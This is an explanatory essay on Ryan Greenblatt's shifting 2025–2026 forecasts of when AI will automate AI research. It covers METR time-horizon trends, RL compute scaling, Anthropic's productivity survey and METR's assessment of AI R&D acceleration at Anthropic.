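Greenblatt was also sympathetic to rates of one breakthrough every 20 years or one every seven, which give chances of 14% and 35%. The possibility of such a breakthrough was part of why he did not give full automation within a few years a very low probability. But he thought one might not be enough. He explained that November, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, that a new method may need new kinds of data and a period of trial and error before companies get the most out of it, which spreads the gains over time. This is consistent with the forecast he gave of only a 15% chance of full automation by the start of 2029.

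Past breakthroughs may be a poor guide to how often new ones will come. A commenter on the September post noted that both of Greenblatt's examples depended on hardware, since AlexNet moved neural networks onto graphics chips and large-scale pretraining linked thousands of those chips together. Greenblatt thought breakthroughs might become rarer as the field grows, because each advance would stand out less among so many. A commenter on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected the opposite, arguing that more researchers with AI assistance might find the next breakthrough in four to six years.

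### Is the trend reliable enough?

Greenblatt's argument depends on METR's trend being steady. One commenter agreed with his conclusion but thought he relied on the trend too much. The commenter objected that the trend was noisy, did not measure quite what people care about, and covered only about two years if the doubtful measurements for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were excluded. The commenter still considered it the best evidence available and thought a slowdown by 2027 was more likely than a speed-up. On AXRP, METR's David Rein was more confident, describing the trend as extremely robust over roughly five years.

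In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr argues that there are too few models to distinguish a real break in the trend from noise, since METR has only about 20 effective data points. joelbkr also says the trend may be steady partly because tasks that are easy to test automatically are also easy to turn into RL environments. If so, progress on a more representative set of tasks would be slower.

Readers disagreed about how well GPT-5 performed in their own work. One said it could usually test and fix code in a real codebase, which Claude Opus 4 almost never could, but another found it much worse than Claude. The scaffold may explain part of the difference, since one user got far better results from GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex than in the code editor Cursor.

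The commenter Vladimir Nesov gave a reason to expect faster progress later. After OpenAI showed that chatbots were worth building, Anthropic needed about a year and a half to catch up, and Google needed more than two years. If companies take about two years to learn to do something well, they would master RL for reasoning models in 2026 or 2027. Someone in the July discussion made a similar point about ChatGPT. By mid-2022, some people wondered whether language models had hit a wall because nobody had turned them into a popular chatbot, and OpenAI did so within months.

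Nesov's argument is harder to answer than the claim about poor environments, because it explains why a method could give disappointing results for a year and still work later. It also fits nostalgebraist's later observation that Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025. But the delayed gains could come at different times for different companies, so progress across the industry might still be fairly smooth.

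### How far RL compute can go

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave another reason to doubt that RL would bring a leap. He compared two graphs from OpenAI's launch of o1. When the model used 100 times more compute to answer, its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in compute for RL training raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times more compute to raise it from 20% to 80%. In general, multiplying RL compute by k helps about as much as multiplying the compute used for answering by √k. By this rule, the 30x increase in RL compute that Greenblatt had thought available in May would help about as much as letting a model think 5.5 times longer.

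Companies had still been able to scale up RL with little extra compute because they started from so little. If a company uses 1% as much compute on RL as on pretraining, increasing RL tenfold raises its total training compute by only about 9%. Once it uses equal amounts on both, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI had suggested that it already used equal amounts for Grok 4, and Ord thought the other leading companies were probably not far off. He expected perhaps another jump or two before scaling RL further would require a large increase in total compute.

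Commenters on the forum version, *How well does RL scale?*, disputed what this meant for progress. One argued that RL also raises the level at which extra thinking time stops helping, and that GPT-4 would not match GPT-5 however long it thought. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but replied that users must pay for that reasoning every time. A typical subscriber pays about $1 a day, and he doubted that many would pay more than $10. The commenter expected businesses to pay much more once AI could do longer and more valuable tasks.

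A commenter named Jacob questioned how general the penalty was. Ord had estimated that it took a millionfold increase in RL compute to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute. Jacob guessed that the RL increase needed was between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold, partly because companies had so far increased RL compute faster than they had improved the data. He expected them to spend more on data as compute became more expensive, which would make RL more efficient. If he is right, better environments would reduce the penalty, but gradually.

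Ord replied that part of the inefficiency might come from attempts getting steadily longer during training, as DeepSeek had reported for its R1 model. If the length of each attempt grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps.

The amount of reasoning models need to reach a given score has also fallen quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* reports that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* adds that companies had already twice found a new way to scale and might do so again. Even if they did not, better algorithms and cheaper chips would increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years. Ord's analysis is therefore stronger evidence against a sudden leap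 from RL alone than against continued progress.

### Anthropic's prediction

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In his November post, Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, but credited Anthropic for making a prediction at all.

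Greenblatt inferred from a description by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that powerful AI could fully automate AI research, do almost all the remote scientific work at any given company in most relevant fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would consider Anthropic's prediction clearly false if AIs could obviously do none of these things by the start of July 2027. Automation of AI research would be the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies. Anthropic's statements ranged from "we expect" to "could", so he assumed that it meant a probability of about 50%.

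Waiting until July 2027 would leave little time to prepare if Anthropic was right, so Greenblatt also worked out what should happen earlier. He took the scenario *AI 2027* and compressed the remaining events into about 60% of the time, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027:

| Date | Speed of research engineers with AI | Length of company engineering tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
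| October 2025 | 1.3x | 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | |

These are Greenblatt's reconstructions, and Anthropic had not endorsed them. To go from one-day to two-week tasks between March and June, the horizon would have to double more than once a month.

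Greenblatt extrapolated METR's trend to a 50% horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks at the end of 2026. He guessed that horizons on a company's own engineering tasks were about half as long, which implied 8 hours, or one working day. He therefore expected December 2026 to look much like the table's entry for March 2026, with research engineers about 1.75 times as fast. By early 2027 he expected them to be about twice as fast, and AI to succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day.

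Greenblatt did not think AI's help with research would close the gap in time. He estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. AI would also have to beat the best engineers at the hardest tasks, and the last few missing skills could take a long time to develop. Even after engineering was fully automated, powerful AI might be another one to four years away.

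Greenblatt gave weight to one opposing argument, which was that AIs had gone from barely able to do agentic programming to fairly good at it in 18 months, so another 18 months might be enough to automate engineering. He agreed that the time-horizon trend was too new to rule this out. He gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times faster by the end of 2026.

A commenter on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* objected that time horizons were doubling every 3.45 months and that the Olympiad results were on that trend. Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 5.5 months but thought a somewhat lower figure was quite likely. The commenter's figure was closer, at least for 2025, when Greenblatt later estimated the doubling time at 3.5 months. But even at the faster rate, the horizon would be only about three days in December 2026, far shorter than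 Anthropic's schedule required.

Another commenter checked the 6% with Laplace's rule of succession, which uses how long a pattern has lasted to estimate the chance that it will continue. After six years on trend, the rule gives a 22% chance of a break within two years. If half of all breaks are upwards, the chance of unusually fast progress is 11%, and only in some of those cases would progress be fast enough to fulfil Anthropic's prediction.

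Greenblatt also wrote down how progress in 2026 would change his forecast. If progress matched his expectations, he would probably move it slightly later, though he would become more confident that current methods could eventually lead to powerful AI. If by June AI had made research engineers three times faster and was usually completing multi-week tasks, he would give full automation about a 20% chance of happening before May 2027 and move his median to around mid-2029. Progress in 2026 was faster than he expected, and he began revising his forecast early in the year.

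## 2026: the shorter forecast and measured research speed-ups

In April 2026, in a post for Redwood Research on large software projects, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from 15% to about 26%. This reversed the cut he had made after GPT-5 and brought his forecast back close to the 25% he had given at the start of 2025.

He also began forecasting parity in AI research, a weaker milestone he took from Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR. A company reaches parity when it would lose less by dismissing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. Dismissing the researchers at that point could still slow the company down noticeably. Greenblatt gave parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028, with a median of early 2031. Cotra's median was about a year earlier.

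Greenblatt's median for AI that beats the top human experts in every important research field was about 3.5 years after his median for parity. But if parity arrives before 2035, he expected the wait to be about 1.75 years. The figures differ because each stage has some chance of taking very long, and those chances add up over several stages and push the median for the last one later.

Greenblatt warned that his numbers were unstable and that he had moved towards later dates in the week before he published them. The numbers also mostly leave out the possibility that governments act aggressively to slow AI down.

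### What changed his mind

Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 performed well above Greenblatt's expectations. He would not have changed his forecast much for that alone, since some models are bound to be large jumps. But Opus 4.6 then beat his already raised expectations. Time horizons had also doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025, faster than the 5.5 months he had forecast.

Other forecasters were also too cautious. In January, Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's tasks. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier. Greenblatt had expected 16 hours by December. The size of the jump is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6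 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Greenblatt also had evidence from outside METR's tests. He had seen AIs with only moderately sophisticated scaffolds complete software projects that would take people months or years. One was a compiler for the programming language C, which Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. Some of the other projects had no results online for the AIs to copy.

He expected companies to increase training compute substantially in 2026, mostly for pretraining, and to get large returns. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss from February supports this. He had also come to think that better scaffolds would help a lot on very large projects, whereas in May 2025 he had thought they added very little to general software engineering. He had previously expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, when the easiest gains from RL were still available, but he now expected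 it to be faster.

### Why easily checked tasks go so well

An AI that has to write a replacement for an existing program can write a large set of tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat the process until the budget runs out. Later tests will often expose its poor decisions. Several AIs can write separate sets of tests, so that one faulty set does not spoil the result. This works best when the AI can improve the software a piece at a time. Greenblatt thought it worked less well for software that relies on difficult algorithms or has many parts running at once.

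When results are easy to check, a company can score attempts during RL, and the AI can correct itself while working. Greenblatt had not properly allowed for this self-correction. He now thought that AIs did far worse when only the company could check the result than when the AIs could check it themselves.

He had expected the 50% time horizon on easily checked tasks that need few new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now put it at around 20 times, and thought well over 100 was plausible. With Opus 4.6's 12 hours as the starting point, the three multiples give:

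| Multiple of METR's horizon | Time horizon | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (his earlier expectation) | 48 hours | Just over one |
| 20 (his April estimate) | 240 hours | Six |
| 100 | 1,200 hours | 30 |

Greenblatt himself estimated that the best public models on 1 March had horizons of a month to several years. But he thought horizons were two or three times shorter on tasks chosen at random from the work inside AI companies than on METR's tests. The same model might therefore have a horizon of about five hours on one kind of work and several weeks on another.

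He also thought growth on the easily checked tasks was already superexponential, which he had not expected so soon when he disagreed with Kokotajlo in August. An AI that reliably notices and fixes its mistakes can keep working on a project of any length, and it reaches this reliability sooner on tasks where mistakes are easy to find.

Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 AIs would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. The two horizons can differ so much because the percentage mostly reflects differences between tasks. An AI might complete half of the projects that take a person several years but fail at more than a tenth of those that take a week. METR's existing tests are too short to check the prediction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded in November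 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### Greenblatt's own trials

Greenblatt built a scaffold that coordinates many AI agents and tried it on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, much of which he could reuse. In each project the AIs did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result matched or beat a commercial program in some respects but had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. Code quality was low in both.

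The AIs did not finish either project to a professional standard, and Greenblatt had to remind them of their priorities and tell them to keep going. He did not say what the projects were, so nobody else can check his estimates.

The AIs did much worse on an AI research task, although it was also easy to check. Greenblatt asked them to improve something people had already optimised heavily, and they made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

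He ran into the same weakness when he tried to automate AI safety research. His system could do parts of straightforward projects that would take a person a day to a few weeks, but the AIs made mediocre choices and approved work that was not good. He partly made up for this by having them do the work far more thoroughly than a person would.

Greenblatt thought AI models' judgment was improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks. He suspected that judgment came mainly from pretraining, or from RL in the particular field, and did not carry over well between fields. He acknowledged that, if so, the faster pretraining progress of 2026 might improve it.

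### How much of AI research is easy to check?

Some parts of AI research suit this way of working. An AI can write a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification and compare it with a slow version known to be correct. It can also build internal tools, or test prompts and scaffolds on a benchmark that takes little compute. Greenblatt was unsure about building RL environments, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is good.

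Most research at AI companies requires expensive experiments or judgment, and often both. A large training run may be the only way to find out whether a change works at full scale, so an AI cannot try thousands of changes and keep the best. Greenblatt therefore expected AIs that were highly skilled only at easily checked tasks to speed up research moderately, until the company ran into some other limit. AIs would need research judgment as good as the best people's to use expensive experiments equally well, and he thought that was at least several years away.

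But AIs might not need to be that good. Much current progress comes from fairly routine research, and he thought fast engineers with mediocre judgment would still be very valuable. With moderate improvements, AIs could take an idea from a person and, on their own, do work on it that would otherwise take months. This possibility is one reason success at a narrow kind of programming changed his forecast for all of AI research.

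### Are these really long tasks?

In August 2025, readers had discussed whether AI could manage long projects by splitting them into short ones. In April 2026, a commenter argued that this was largely what Greenblatt had observed. The commenter proposed a different measure, which was the shortest stint that would be enough to complete a project if an unlimited supply of people each worked on it for one stint and then left.

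To copy an existing program, for example, a newcomer could pick one failing test, see how the original behaves, write the missing piece and hand the work to someone else. Such a team would probably produce code that is hard to maintain and fails wherever there are no tests, much as AIs do. By this measure, the horizon might be a few days or a week instead of months or a year. The commenter agreed that the recent results were evidence of faster progress, but expected weaker performance on work that is hard to divide.

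Greenblatt broadly agreed that a few days was plausible on this measure. He objected that he had not assumed unlimited spending, since he allowed the AI a budget of 1% to 100% of the cost of the human work. He also pointed out that a week-long horizon on this measure would matter much more than the same horizon on ordinary tasks, because an AI that can match a succession of people who each stay for a week might speed up AI research a great deal. AIs might also become better than people at this kind of work, because they can quickly read the notes that earlier copies leave behind.

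The commenter replied that this would mean a different path to automation, in which preparation takes more work and humans stay closely involved for longer. The very long horizons in Greenblatt's post are therefore weak evidence about research that nobody knows how to divide up. The speed-up AI already gives the companies that build it is more direct evidence.

### Fourfold productivity at Anthropic

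In April, Anthropic described its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview and reported a survey in which staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Greenblatt responded in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that if this were true in the strongest sense, he would expect parity in about 2.5 years instead of five. Almost all of that change would come from learning that AI was already much closer to automating research than he had thought.

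He defined the strongest sense of a fourfold speed-up as one where the company would be equally happy if its staff had no AI but did everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings. Hiring four times as many people would help much less. This definition also differs from saying that this week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, because people use AI for extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

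He then estimated how much faster AI itself would improve:

speed of algorithmic progress = (staff speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × (speed of algorithmic progress) + ⅓

Each quantity is a multiple of its level without AI assistance. The second line reflects his view that about two thirds of progress comes from algorithms and a third from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. If experiment compute stays the same and staff work four times as fast, algorithms improve 2.14 times as fast and AI overall improves about 1.75 times as fast.

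The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Greenblatt considered 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The choice makes a large difference to the speed of AI progress:

| Staff speed | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.09x | 1.18x | 1.24x |
| 4x | 1.34x | 1.76x | 2.09x |
| 10x | 1.66x | 2.70x | 3.67x |

Greenblatt himself estimated that staff were sped up by 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. In his November post for Redwood Research, he had not expected engineers to reach that speed-up until December 2026. He had low confidence in these numbers, but he had talked to Anthropic employees and thought the well-informed ones would give a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x. Anthropic initially disclosed almost nothing about how it ran the survey, but later published more detail, which he welcomed.

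A commenter suggested that individuals could each work four times faster without the company doing so, because some other step would hold it up. Greenblatt agreed in principle but doubted that this was the main explanation. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers of this kind.

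### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, followed eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x.

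The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune theirs more closely to benchmarks.

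METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation and saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from competitors. It added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Accepting the 80% figure therefore requires more trust in METR's judgment than accepting the 1.9x figure.

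Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had predicted a much smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15x to 1.3x. This fits Greenblatt's April formula, which converts a staff speed of 1.55x into 1.18x. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase that METR found, its contribution is about 1.8x, well above his range. At METR's lower figure of 1.3x, AI's contribution would be 1.24x, so METR's uncertainty is just wide enough to include his prediction.

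Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result, but he was surprised that so many others were. He noted that Anthropic itself had estimated at least 1.5x six weeks earlier. The acceleration is harder to see from outside, because with only the public models it could look like a single jump with Mythos. Including Anthropic's unreleased models strengthens the case for a lasting change in pace.

### How much faster are the researchers?

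AI must more than double researchers' speed to double the pace of AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasoned that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because the growth of training compute had not changed. She assumed that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so researchers' speed would have to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, leaving harder ones to find. Allowing for this, she estimated that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast.

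Greenblatt, who had joined METR that autumn, helped Cotra with the modelling. She also works there, though not on the assessment, so both were responding to their own employer's findings. Under his April formula, staff would have to work 5.3 times as fast to double progress, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. An exponent of 0.7 lowers this to 3.7 times, and one of 0.3 raises it to 21. Cotra noted that Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, but such reports have the same weaknesses as the survey that Greenblatt criticised.

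Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used Greenblatt's formula to argue that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If labour and experiment compute both rise 2.5 times, algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast and overall progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have produced only a 1.44x speed-up. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is not quite the same as compute for experiments. Still, if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its staff faster, AI is indirectly responsible for some of that effect too.

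Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was already speeding up research much more than he had realised, so full automation was closer and approaching faster. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. In April, Greenblatt had given full automation only about a 26% chance by the end of 2028.

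Greenblatt's April probabilities are the latest found. He wrote then that a true fourfold staff speed-up would move his median date for parity to about late 2028. If Cotra's tenfold estimate is roughly right, Anthropic passed the fourfold level within seven months, but learning this in November is somewhat weaker evidence for an early date than learning it in April would have been.
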